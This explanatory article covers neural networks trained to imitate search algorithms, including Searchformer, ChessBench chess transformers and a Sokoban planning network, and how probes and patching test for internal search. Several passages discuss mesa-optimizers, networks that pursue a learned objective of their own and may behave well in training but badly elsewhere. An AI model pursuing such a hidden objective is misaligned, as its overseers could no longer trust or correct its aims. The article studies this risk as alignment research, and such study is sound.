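# Networks trained to imitate search algorithms and the internal solutions they learn

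## How a network is trained on the output of a search algorithm

A search algorithm solves a problem by generating possible actions, working out where they lead, and choosing among them on that basis. Chess engines, route planners and logic solvers all do this afresh for every new problem. For more than a decade, researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce the output of such a program, called the *teacher*. Sometimes this output is only the final answer, and sometimes it also includes a written log of the steps. Some networks perform nearly as well as their teachers. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on the judgements of the chess engine Stockfish, and it plays fast games against humans at grandmaster level without a search program around it. Whether such a network has learned to search or reaches similar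 answers some other way depends on its internal workings and cannot be determined from its chess rating.

### Three search algorithms

Minimax is the classical method for two-player games. The program lists its own legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on to some depth. It scores the final positions with an evaluation function and carries the scores back, taking the highest at its own turns and the lowest at the opponent's. Suppose one move allows replies worth 5 or −3 to the program, and another allows replies worth 1 or 2. Minimax selects the second move, because a competent opponent would answer the first with the reply worth −3. Chess engines that use minimax add alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot change the result.

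Monte Carlo tree search samples the tree. It plays out many simulated continuations from the current state and steers later ones toward actions that have done well so far. Guo, Singh and colleagues, in *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play Using Offline Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2014), used a common version called UCT. In each state along a simulated continuation, UCT picks the action with the highest value of

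average reward so far + √(ln N / n),

where N is the number of earlier visits to that state and n is the number of times the search has tried that action there. The square root favours neglected actions. After 100 visits to a state, an action tried 50 times gets a bonus of about 0.3 and an action tried twice gets about 1.5. So the search keeps returning to weak-looking moves now and then, but spends most of its effort on the good ones. The number of times it explored each move is the *visit count*, and by the end of a search the counts amount to a ranking of the moves.

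A* ("A star") finds the shortest route from a start to a goal. It keeps a frontier of places it has reached but not yet explored, and a closed set of places it has explored. For each place it records the length of the route from the start and an estimate, called the heuristic, of the distance left to the goal. At each step it takes the place on the frontier with the lowest sum of the two, moves it to the closed set and adds its neighbours to the frontier. On a grid without diagonal moves, the usual estimate is the Manhattan distance, which counts the columns and rows between a cell and the goal and ignores walls. Walls can only make a route longer, so the estimate is never too high, which guarantees that A* returns a shortest route.

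### Transformers and imitation training

Most networks that researchers now train on the output of search algorithms are transformers, the design behind large language models. A transformer receives its input as a sequence of tokens, which may be words, numbers or the squares of a chessboard, and represents each token as a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these lists. In each layer, an operation called attention brings information from other tokens into each token's list, and another operation transforms each list separately. The last layer produces a probability for every possible output. One run from input to output is called a *forward pass*.

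The number of layers in a network is fixed. The largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained has 16, so it applies the same 16 layers of sequential computation to a trivial endgame and a complicated middlegame. Stockfish can search deeper if a user gives it more time. A standard transformer can do more computation only by generating tokens before its answer. It runs one forward pass for each token, adds the token to its input and runs again.

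Imitation training is ordinary supervised learning with the teacher's output as the label. Take a problem x and the teacher's output for it, a sequence of tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₘ. At each position the network receives the problem and the teacher's earlier tokens, and assigns probabilities to the next one. The loss is

−[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)],

and gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to bring it down. A token to which the network gave a probability of 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the loss, and a token at 0.5 adds about 0.69. For a chess network that outputs a single move, the sum has one term. After training there is no teacher to supply the earlier tokens, and the network continues from its own.

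### How much of the search the data reveal

Training data can include more or less of a search algorithm's work. The sparsest data contain only the chosen answer or a score for how good it is. To build the public dataset ChessBench, Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds per position and recorded its estimated chance of winning. They did the same for every legal move and took the move with the highest estimate as the best one. The dataset doesn't include the lines Stockfish examined to reach its estimates.

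Other datasets summarise the search, usually through visit counts. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) trained a transformer for the engine Leela Chess Zero on games the engine had played against itself. For each position, the network had to predict the share of the search's playouts that each move received. These shares show when two moves were nearly tied, for example at 48% and 45%, which a label naming only the top move would not.

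The most complete data are *traces*, which log every step of the search, including the branches it abandoned. *Beyond A** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a small maze. The paper introduced Searchformer, a transformer that learned to write out A* searches and later to shorten them. The maze is a 3-by-3 grid with the start at cell (0,2) and the goal at cell (1,0). The network's prompt lists these two cells and the walls. One wall must be at (1,2), because A* never adds that cell to its frontier even though it is next to the start.

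A *solution-only model* trains on the prompt followed by the path:

plan 0 2, plan 0 1, plan 0 0, plan 1 0

That is twelve tokens for a three-step walk. A value label would be even shorter, since it is only the number 3, the distance from start to goal.

A *trace-trained model* is trained on the same prompt, followed by A*'s log and then the same path. In the log, "create" marks the addition of a cell to the frontier and "close" marks its move to the closed set. Each line gives the cell, its cost from the start and its Manhattan distance to the goal. The letter c precedes the cost and the distance so that the network can distinguish them from coordinates.

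| Line in the trace | Cost from start | Distance to goal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| create 0 2 c0 c3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| close 0 2 c0 c3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| create 0 1 c1 c2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| close 0 1 c1 c2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| create 0 0 c2 c1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| create 1 1 c2 c1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| close 0 0 c2 c1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| create 1 0 c3 c0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| close 1 0 c3 c0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The start, (0,2), is one column and two rows from the goal, (1,0), so the distance is 3 and the cost so far is 0. At (0,1), the cost is 1 and the remaining distance is 2. At (0,0) and (1,1), the cost is 2 and the remaining distance is 1. The cost and distance always add up to 3, the length of the shortest path, so in this maze the heuristic was exactly right at every cell A* reached.

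The cells (0,0) and (1,1) were both on the frontier with equal sums, so A* could have closed either one next. It closed (0,0) and never returned to (1,1), though the route through (1,1) is just as short. The path alone does not show that there was a choice. Lehnert and colleagues made one dataset in which A* broke ties by a fixed rule, which the network had to learn from examples, and another in which it broke them at random. On the random data, the loss is lowest for a network that gives each option the same probability as A* does, here one half for each cell.

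Unlike A*, Monte Carlo tree search on the same maze would keep visit counts. From (0,1), it might send 47 of 100 simulated walks through (0,0), 45 through (1,1) and 8 back toward the start (invented figures). Those shares would give a network trained on them evidence that two of the moves are about equally good, but no evidence about the order in which the search tried them or what lay further along each walk.

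In *Dualformer*, Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained on data between full traces and solutions alone by removing different amounts of A*'s traces. Their mildest setting deletes the "close" lines, which would leave five of the nine lines in the small maze's log. The next also deletes the cost and distance numbers, leaving 15 of the log's original 45 tokens. The third also drops 30% of the remaining "create" lines at random, and the last leaves only the path, as in solution-only training.

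Lehnert and colleagues worked with mazes and with Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares. Including search traces made the sequences 10 to 100 times longer, and some Sokoban traces ran to almost 100,000 tokens. But the traces also make each step easier to predict, because the researchers designed them so that the preceding tokens are enough to predict the next one. A model trained only on solutions has to get from a list of walls to the right path without writing any intermediate steps.

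Later papers use the same training method but change the search algorithm or the notation. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) uses the same "create" and "close" lines for 500,000 larger mazes, while *Beyond Semantics* (2025) includes an experiment that writes each A* step as an English sentence. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) trains on the output of depth-first search for one set of mazes. This algorithm follows a branch to its end before it backs up and tries another.

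### Where the practice came from

The Atari experiments of Guo and colleagues are an early example with neural networks and already include most elements of the method. UCT played the games well but took seconds to choose each action, in games that run at 60 frames a second. It also used the game's emulator to simulate what would happen next. The researchers had UCT play each of seven games 800 times, which took a few days per game, and trained a convolutional network, a design suited to images, on the results. The labels were UCT's estimated values for all the actions in one version and only the actions it chose in another. The network chose each action from the last four screen images, without the emulator, in about a ten-thousandth of a second.

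All the examples came from UCT's own games, so a network that made a mistake could reach states that UCT never reached and for which it had no examples. In a further version, the researchers therefore took only the first 200 games from UCT. The partly trained network played the next 200 while UCT supplied the action it would have chosen in each state, and they repeated this until they had 800 games. The resulting network averaged 2,701 points in Seaquest, compared with 3,257 for UCT and 1,705 for DQN, the best earlier network that played in real time. In Space Invaders the network was much further behind UCT, with 670 points to UCT's 2,354. The network's average was higher than DQN's in six of the seven games and lower than UCT's in all seven.

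UCT itself stayed the same throughout. In 2017 Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber described expert iteration, in which a network learns from a tree search and then guides the next round of searches. This guidance makes the searches stronger, so they give the network better examples to learn from. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, published the same year, used this kind of loop to learn Go from random play. Its policy network, which outputs a probability for each move, trained on the visit counts of the searches it guided. Its value network, which estimates the outcome of a position, trained on the results of the games. The two networks shared most of their layers. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source version of AlphaZero.

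Lehnert and colleagues point out that systems of this family treat the search as a black box, so the network learns only from the search's output. Training on traces lets the network also learn from the internal steps that the log records.

### What the loss leaves open

The network affects the loss only through its output probabilities, so two networks that assign the same probabilities get the same loss, even if only one of them compares routes through the maze. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a February 2023 experiment at the research organisation FAR AI, in which a network trained on mazes and their solutions learned to fill dead ends. This method repeatedly blocks off cells that have only one exit until only the route remains, and it doesn't require comparing routes.

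Training on traces narrows the range of methods a network could have learned, but still leaves more than one. A trace-trained model has to name the right cell on every "close" line, so a correct log follows A*. However, the loss still doesn't depend on how the network picks that cell within the forward pass. The network might compare the sums for all the cells on the frontier, as A* does, or it might use some regularity in the order of the earlier lines that usually gives the same cell.

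AI-safety researchers care whether a network searches internally because such a network might search for something other than what its designers intended. They call a network that optimizes for an objective of its own a mesa-optimizer. It could behave well in training and badly elsewhere. According to *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models*, mazes are well suited to studying this problem because they offer many ways to change the conditions after training and watch what the network does.

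## What would count as search inside a network

The loss doesn't depend on how a network reaches its output, so testing a claim that a network searches requires a definition of search. The usual starting point is the definition of an optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper that introduced the word mesa-optimizer. Under this definition, a system is an optimizer if it looks through a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022), an essay about finding search in transformers, quotes this definition.

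Under this definition, a network that plays a game or solves a maze performs *internal search* if it represents specific future moves or states, represents more than one alternative, and chooses based on where the alternatives lead. If it represents only one future line and uses that to choose the next move, it performs only *look-ahead*.

### Six methods behind the same answer

In Lehnert and colleagues' small maze, A* moved from (0,1) to (0,0), though moving to (1,1) would have been equally good. A solution-only model could produce the same step in at least six ways.

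The network could have memorised the answer, so that this exact list of walls retrieves this exact path. It could use heuristics, such as "step toward the goal's row if no wall is in the way", which depend on features of the present state and don't work out what follows. Or it could have learned an amortised approximation, a function fitted to many finished searches that returns roughly the remaining distance from each neighbouring cell. Such a function may itself consist of heuristics, so the last two descriptions overlap. They differ clearly when the heuristics are few and crude, because those go wrong in the same situations however much data the network is trained on, while an amortised approximation gets closer to the search as the data and the network grow.

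A network that looks ahead along one line would represent (0,0) and then (1,0), and take the first step because that line reaches the goal. A network that searches internally would also represent the line through (1,1), and choose between the two lines by comparing their outcomes.

The last possibility is an exact algorithm different from the teacher's, such as the dead-end filling in the FAR AI experiment. The network in *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* trained on 9-by-9 mazes and ran on a 33-by-33 maze. The mazes had no loops, so only one path connected any two cells. The network appeared to spread a negative signal from the dead ends and a positive one from the start and the goal, and to wait at each junction until only one branch was undecided. This method would get stuck in Lehnert's maze, because (0,1), (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) form a loop and no cell on a loop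 is a dead end.

The table lists what each method predicts. "Extra computation" means more iterations in a recurrent network, which applies the same layers repeatedly, or more tokens before the answer in a transformer.

| Method | New problems of the familiar kind | Harder or unusual problems | Extra computation | Internal representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | Fails unless the problem nearly matches a stored one | Fails | No benefit | A key for the problem and its stored answer |
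| Collection of heuristics | Succeeds where features keep their usual meaning | Fails where a familiar feature misleads | Little benefit | Features of the present state |
| Amortised approximation | Comes close to the teacher | Gets worse with distance from the training data | Little benefit | Scores for actions, without the future states behind them |
| Look-ahead along one line | Succeeds if the first line is sound | Fails if the first line is wrong or too long | Extends the line | Future moves of one line |
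| Internal search | Succeeds even where the obvious move fails | Gets worse when the tree outgrows the available computation | Allows more or longer lines | Several lines, their values and a comparison |
| Exact algorithm unlike the teacher's | Always succeeds | Succeeds at any size with enough steps, until an assumption such as "no loops" fails | Helps until the algorithm finishes | The algorithm's own quantities, such as filled cells |

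The predictions in the first three columns rarely identify a single method. A large amortised approximation may do well on most hard problems, and look-ahead, search and dead-end filling all benefit from more iterations. The last column distinguishes the methods better, but checking those predictions requires looking inside the network.

### Amortised and direct optimization

The word "amortised" comes from statistics, and Beren Millidge brought it into this debate in the essay *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*. A direct optimizer works out an answer to each new problem when it meets it, as Monte Carlo tree search does. If U(x, a) is the score of candidate a on problem x, it computes

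a*(x) = the a with the highest U(x, a).

An amortised optimizer starts from problems x₁, …, x_N with known solutions y₁, …, y_N. Training looks for the parameters φ of a function f that minimise the total loss

L(f_φ(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f_φ(x_N), y_N),

and for a new problem the system simply returns f_φ(x). Producing the dataset and fitting the function is expensive, but the cost spreads over every later use, like the cost of a machine over the goods it makes.

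The second formula does not include the score U, which affects the network only through the solutions in the dataset. Changing U therefore changes a direct optimizer's answers immediately, but an amortised optimizer keeps giving the old answers until someone retrains it.

Millidge argues that, with unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the best solution, while an amortised one arrives at the best prediction of the solutions in its dataset. For a network trained on ChessBench, the best possible result is therefore to predict what Stockfish would conclude in 50 milliseconds, including any systematic mistakes. An amortised player also needs millions of games to learn from, whereas a tree search needs only the rules and enough time. With more computation, a direct optimizer's behaviour can change without limit, but an amortised optimizer's can change only as far as its function generalises.

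Many systems combine direct and amortised optimization. AlphaGo, for example, uses amortised networks to guide a direct tree search. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats them as two ends of a spectrum.

In these terms, the question about mesa-optimizers is whether training an amortised optimizer can produce a direct one inside it. Millidge thinks this is possible, because for some problems the best way to predict the solution may be to solve the problem. But Millidge expects powerful direct optimizers to be hard to fit into current networks, which have a fixed-length forward pass and no built-in way to branch. This inference depends on direct optimization inside a network needing the loops and branches of a hand-written tree search, which nobody has shown.

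### Why the definition may miss some searches

NicholasKees and janus doubt that a learned search would resemble A* or Monte Carlo tree search. People rarely list complete solutions and score them. Strong chess players treat a familiar group of pawns as a single unit, which shrinks the space they have to search. They also search over constraints. A player who notices a threat can ignore every plan that doesn't address it, without representing any of those plans. A researcher who looks only for future moves would miss the candidates in this kind of search, which are threats.

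Defining search more broadly, as any process that narrows many possibilities down to one, includes too much. Under that definition, any process that picks one of 32 possible moves would count as search because it supplies five bits of selection (2⁵ = 32). An image classifier would also count, since it narrows an enormous range of possible images down to one label, yet few people worry that classifiers optimize in the relevant sense.

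Familiar search procedures don't share a set of steps. Random generation with pruning creates many candidates and discards most. Gradient descent keeps one candidate and modifies it. Binary search begins with every option and repeatedly removes half. A definition that covers all three would hardly help an experimenter decide what to look for, but one that describes only tree search could exclude whatever the network learned.

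One way around this is to look separately for the parts of a search, such as where the network scores options or where it eliminates them. Each part is easier to define than search as a whole. But finding a scoring step doesn't reveal what the whole process aims at, and a chain of approximate steps may have no consistent aim. Safety researchers are interested in search largely because they hope to find such an aim and, if necessary, replace it.

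NicholasKees and janus also consider whether training would produce search in a transformer. A search program can be much shorter than a book of the openings it would find, which might make search easier to learn. But search requires computation, and each transformer layer has its own weights, so a search that evaluates positions at five successive depths would need five separately learned copies of its evaluation function. They leave open the possibility that transformers rely on "a giant bag of heuristics" and do nothing like search.

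The narrow definition is still useful because experiments can test whether a network meets it. But a network that fails the test may still search over threats or other objects that nobody has thought to look for.

### Three hard cases

Suppose someone ran Stockfish on every position a player could ever meet and stored the chosen moves in a table. The table would play exactly as well as Stockfish, and in ordinary play no one could tell them apart from their moves alone. But Stockfish would have done all the searching beforehand, and the table would only look up memorised answers, without considering future positions or comparing moves. This difference would show if the goal changed to losing all one's pieces. Stockfish with a new evaluation function would adapt immediately, while the table would keep returning the old moves.

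A network that represents one future line and no rejected ones is harder to classify. It may have compared several lines and erased the rejected ones before anyone measured its state, or it may have picked a plausible first move and extended it without comparing it to others. Until someone finds a rejected line, or a point at which the network could have switched to one, the evidence supports look-ahead but not search.

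The third case is a network that scores all 30 legal moves in a position at once and plays the one with the highest score. The network searches if it represents the positions that each move leads to and its scores depend on them, but it has an amortised approximation if it computes the scores directly from features of the current board. Scoring the moves in parallel can still be search, since the definition doesn't require candidates to be considered in turn. Ranking the options is not enough by itself, because every language model ranks all possible next tokens and would then count as a search algorithm.

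### Behaviour, probes and interventions

Researchers have three main kinds of evidence about which of these methods a network uses. Behavioural tests measure how well the network does on new and harder problems or with extra computation. They can rule out some methods, such as memorisation when a network solves thousands of unseen mazes. But they can't show that the network represents future states, because a good enough function of the present state could produce the same moves.

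A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to read a particular fact from a network's internal state. In its common linear form it computes

p = softmax(Wh + b),

where h is the list of numbers that makes up the internal state, W and b are learned, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. If p reliably gives the move that the network will make five turns later, the state contains information about that move.

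The network may not use the information a probe finds, and may not have planned anything. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its outputs far in advance, though counting by twos takes no planning. The probe itself can also work out the answer from a description of the problem. Researchers check for this by training a second probe on the raw input and comparing the two.

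The third kind of evidence comes from changing the internal state and watching the output. In *activation patching*, researchers save activations from a run on one input and write them over the corresponding activations during a run on another (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). If the output changes toward that of the first run, those activations carry information that the network uses.

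Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that probing and patching can give very different results. They gave language models the first line of a rhyming couplet and trained probes on the state at the line break, before the second line began. In the largest models of three families, Ma and Rui could decode information about the coming rhyme from that state. They then replaced it with the state from a couplet that called for a different rhyme. Patching the most effective layer made Gemma-3-27B switch to the other rhyme in 63% of its completions, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never switched. Those two models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line and did not use the copy at the line break.

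Patching can also miss important components. Ma and Rui measured no effect when they replaced the outputs of single attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) in Gemma. Replacing the three heads that attended most strongly to the rhyme word had almost no effect, but replacing the top five changed the rhyme 46% of the time. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) explain why this can happen. The standard patching measure mixes a component's own effect with effects that depend on the state of other components, so it can hide an important component or make another look more important than it is.

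If patching the representation of a future move clearly changes the present move, the network looks ahead, but this may not establish that it searches. To show search, an experimenter also has to find the network's representations of alternative moves, change its estimate of how good one of them is, and check whether its choice changes.

### A network that learned to plan in Sokoban

Researchers have come closest to this standard with a network that wasn't trained to imitate a search program. Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind introduced its design in 2019. The network learns Sokoban through reinforcement learning alone. In later versions, it receives +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for every step. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network has three recurrent layers and runs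 through them three times before each move, which makes nine layers of sequential computation. It also keeps its internal state between moves, so it can continue a calculation from one move to the next.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a version with 1.29 million parameters. When they made it wait six steps before moving, it solved an extra 4.7% of levels, and the wait helped most on levels with long solutions. Without the wait, it sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, despite the penalty for each step. The wait removed about 75% of these circles, which suggests that the network had learned in training to gain computing time by pacing.

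This looks like search, but a reader's comment on *Pacing Outside the Box*, a summary of the work, suggested that the extra steps might instead let the network extract more complex features from the current board, as a deeper network would. The benefit of waiting also didn't correlate with the number of positions A* had to examine on a level. This is evidence against a close resemblance to A*, but not against other kinds of search.

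In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a separately trained network of the same design. They counted a network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences and acted on them. They trained probes to predict from the network's activations, for each square of the board, whether a box would later be pushed off it and in which direction. These probes far outperformed probes given only the board. Together, the predicted pushes formed routes that grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the routes became more accurate when the network had extra time.

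Bush and colleagues then tried to make the network take a worse route. On levels with a short and a long way to the same place, they added the probes' direction vectors to the internal state, marking the short way as unused and the start of the long way as planned. The agent walked the long way in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, and pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81%. Random vectors of similar size succeeded in at most 34% of cases. So the network acts on its plans, but the evidence that it evaluates them was weaker and came mostly from examples in which it planned an unworkable route and then replaced it.

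Taufeeque and colleagues faced the second hard case in 2024. They said they had conclusive evidence for a causal plan but very little evidence for search, because they could not find two plans represented at the same time or anything that chose between them.

In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found both by studying the weights. The network's internal state consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, each laid out like the board. Many channels each represent a single direction of movement, and a high value on a square means that the box should be pushed in that direction from there. Small sets of weights extend a path of these moves one square at a time, straight ahead by default and around a corner when the straight path stops. Negative signals from walls and targets end the extension.

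When a level has two equally good routes for a box, both appear in the channels at first. Channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, so the route with slightly stronger activation soon suppresses the other. When the researchers set the weights between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

The network discards bad routes in a similar way. In one level, a path ran into a wall, and a negative signal travelled back along it to an earlier junction, where another path then took over. When the researchers reversed the sign of the signal at the wall, the network no longer backed up and instead planned a route straight through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same change stopped a path from fading in 85% of cases in the channels for distant moves and 49% in those for imminent ones. Here the network represents alternative routes, and changing what one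 of them leads to changes which route survives.

This is internal search by the definition above, although it differs from the textbook kind. The network plans for each box separately and never represents a complete future board. A path's strength serves as its value but does not measure its length. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two unfinished routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. The network took the longer one because its straight final stretch arrived with a stronger signal. It usually takes short routes because they connect sooner. The researchers call the network a mesa-optimizer because it plans and its learned values differ from its training reward. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they more cautiously call the valuation "sort of a value function".

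The researchers could not label 21 of the channels and can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. They did find the same kinds of channels and weights in four more networks trained from different random starts.

Their account also predicted how to repair a failure. On a 40-by-40 level, four times as wide as those in training, the path signals faded after 10 to 15 squares and the network failed. Multiplying the weights that maintain its internal state by 1.2 let the paths reach further, and the network solved the level. Multiplying them by 1.4 made the plan run in a loop that it could not back out of.

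This was possible partly because the Sokoban network applies the same path-extending weights at every square and every step. A standard transformer trained on a teacher's answers would have to learn those weights separately in each layer. Taufeeque and colleagues accept that a transformer might learn a different algorithm even for Sokoban.

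## Learning a chess engine's judgements without its search

Unlike the Sokoban network, the chess transformers in the ChessBench experiments had a very strong teacher, but only one forward pass for each judgement. Their results show how much of a search's output a network can reproduce under that limit, and comparisons with engines that search during play indicate how much it loses by not searching.

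### From Stockfish's scores to training labels

Ruoss and colleagues downloaded 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess in February 2023. They extracted the positions and removed duplicates, which left about 530 million. They then had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. With roughly 30 legal moves per position, this produced 15.3 billion move values, called action-values. A single copy of Stockfish would have needed 8,864 days to compute them.

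Stockfish scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted each score into a chance of winning with a formula that Lichess uses:

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns)).

For an advantage of one pawn, or 100 centipawns, the exponential is about 0.692, and 100/1.692 gives 59.1%. The researchers divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins, each about 0.78 percentage points wide. The one-pawn advantage falls into the 76th bin, which covers 58.6% to 59.4%. The network outputs a probability for each bin, as an image classifier does for each category of object.

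The training label also gives some weight to neighbouring bins, so that training penalises a small error less than a large one. The weights follow a bell curve centred on the true value, with a standard deviation of three quarters of a bin. For the one-pawn advantage, about 49% of the weight goes to the 76th bin, 29% to the 77th and 18% to the 75th.

The formula flattens at the extremes. An advantage of ten pawns gives 97.5% and one of eleven gives 98.3%. Everything above about thirteen pawns falls into the top bin, together with all forced mates, which the researchers recorded as 100%. Stockfish reports how many moves a mate will take, but the labels omit this number, so training on them does not favour a mate in three over a mate in five. In one game, a ChessBench network had a mate in three but played a check that led to mate in five. The network receives no record of its earlier moves,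 so it can switch from one winning plan to another without completing either, and sometimes it fails to win.

### Three targets and three players

Ruoss and colleagues trained networks on three kinds of label and built a player from each.

The action-value network receives the position as 77 tokens and one candidate move as another token. An ordinary program runs it once for every legal move a in position s and averages the bin values z, weighted by their probabilities:

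Q(s, a) = Σ z · P(z | s, a).

The program plays the move with the highest average.

The state-value network receives only a position and estimates the winning chances of the side to move. To choose a move, the program runs the network on the position after each legal move and picks the move that gives the opponent the lowest estimated chances.

The best-move network outputs a probability for each of the 1,968 moves that the notation allows, and the program plays the most probable legal one. This method, which the paper calls *behavioural cloning*, needs only one forward pass per turn.

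Ruoss and colleagues describe all three players as searchless, but the program around the network does a different amount of work in each. The state-value program runs a minimax search one move deep. The action-value program generates no positions, but it compares the moves after the network has scored each one in a separate forward pass. Any search inside that network must therefore be through what follows a given move. Only the best-move network makes the whole choice in a single pass.

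### How well the networks play

For their main results, the researchers trained action-value networks with 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters. They measured playing strength in Elo ratings. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91%, counting a draw as half a win. The table gives ratings from a tournament among the engines and the share of 10,000 Lichess puzzles that each solved. An engine solves a puzzle only if it finds every move of the solution.

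| Player | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChessBench, 9M parameters | None | 2025 | 88.9% |
| ChessBench, 136M | None | 2259 | 94.5% |
| ChessBench, 270M | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network | None | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network | None | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, complete | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
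| Leela, value network | None | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, complete | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, the teacher | 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16, normal use | 1.5 s per position | 2935 | 100.0% |

The largest ChessBench network is rated 412 Elo points below its teacher, so the teacher should score about 91% against it. The teacher was a handicapped version of Stockfish, because it had to spend 50 milliseconds on each possible move, including hopeless ones. Stockfish was 224 points stronger when it could divide about the same total time freely among the moves.

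The network became famous for the grandmaster-level rating of 2895 it reached in 174 blitz games against humans on Lichess. Against mostly other bots there, it reached only 2299. Its tournament rating is also 2299, but this doesn't confirm the figure, because the researchers fixed the tournament scale by assigning the network its rating against bots.

Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference of almost 600 points between the network's ratings against people and against bots. People tend to resign lost positions, while bots play on and give the network a chance to lose its advantage. Few people on Lichess play against bots, so the ratings of the two groups may not be comparable. Bots may also exploit tactical mistakes more reliably. Strong players the researchers recruited traced most of the losses against bots to one tactical blunder per game. In one game, the network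 rated a rook capture highly although Stockfish rated it as bad, but on the next move the two evaluations agreed. Even a short search could have used that later evaluation in choosing the earlier move.

The Lichess games also used some search. When the network gave its top five moves winning chances above 99% and Stockfish confirmed this, the program played whichever of them Stockfish rated highest. Another rule helped the network avoid draws by repetition, which it can't detect from a single position. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master" to "grandmaster" for networks of this kind, because the ratings come from online blitz or engine tournaments and nobody has tested the networks at classical time controls.

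Puzzle scores can also be a poor guide to playing strength, because a puzzle has a decisive move to find and most positions in a game don't. The largest ChessBench network solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with 400 simulations, yet AlphaZero was 171 points stronger in the tournament. Miłosz and colleagues trained a Leela network further on puzzle solutions alone. Its score on a large set of new puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by about 258 points.

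### What the network needs to learn well

Ruoss and colleagues tested their design choices on smaller networks of about 9 million parameters, trained on one million games. The action-value network solved 83.3% of 1,000 puzzles, compared with 77.5% for the state-value network and 65.7% for the best-move network.

The advantage of action-values came mainly from their number, since each position supplies about 30 of them but only one state-value and one best move. When the researchers gave each network 40 million examples, the action-value and state-value players were about equally strong, at 252 and 264 Elo points above the best-move player. Best-move labels contain no information about how good the chosen move is or how close the alternatives came. The researchers suspect that labels with the teacher's full distribution over moves would close most of the gap.

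They also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters the same, so the deeper networks were narrower. They reasoned that a transformer might carry out the steps of a search across its layers, in which case more layers would allow a longer search.

| Layers | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 40.5% | 44.3% |
| 8 | 79.5% | 60.7% |
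| 16 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| 32 | 79.5% | 61.2% |

The gains stop at about 16 layers, and the 4-layer network did worse than the 2-layer one on both measures. Ruoss and colleagues don't explain this dip. They give a single figure for each depth, so it may come from one bad training run, but it doesn't fit the simple idea that every extra layer adds a step of search. The improvement from 2 to 16 layers is weak evidence for internal search, because extra layers, like the Sokoban network's extra steps, may only extract better features of the current board. The plateau also doesn't show that 16 layers are enough for chess, since the 32-layer network was narrower and all the networks were small.

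The mixture of positions mattered as much as depth. Removing duplicates had made common openings rarer in the training data than in real games, and restoring the natural frequencies lowered puzzle accuracy from 83.3% to 49.9%. Training on more games also helped. Networks with 7 million parameters or more began to overfit when trained on only 10,000 games, fitting the training positions at the expense of new ones. With 100,000 games or more, the overfitting stopped and larger networks did better.

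### Why memorisation can't explain the results

The researchers took their test positions from 1,000 games played in March 2023, a month after the training games. Even so, 14.7% of the test positions also occur in the training data, mostly because players repeat popular openings. For the puzzles, only 1.33% of the starting positions do, or about 133 of 10,000. Even if the largest network had solved all of those from memory, it would still have solved about 95.3% of the rest.

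This rules out a table of stored positions and answers, but it doesn't show which of the other methods the network uses. A new position can contain a familiar pattern, such as a king trapped behind its own pawns, and a network could learn how such patterns usually affect Stockfish's score without representing any future move. The training and test games also come from the same website and much the same population of players. The network does worse under less familiar conditions, such as when the pieces start in shuffled positions.

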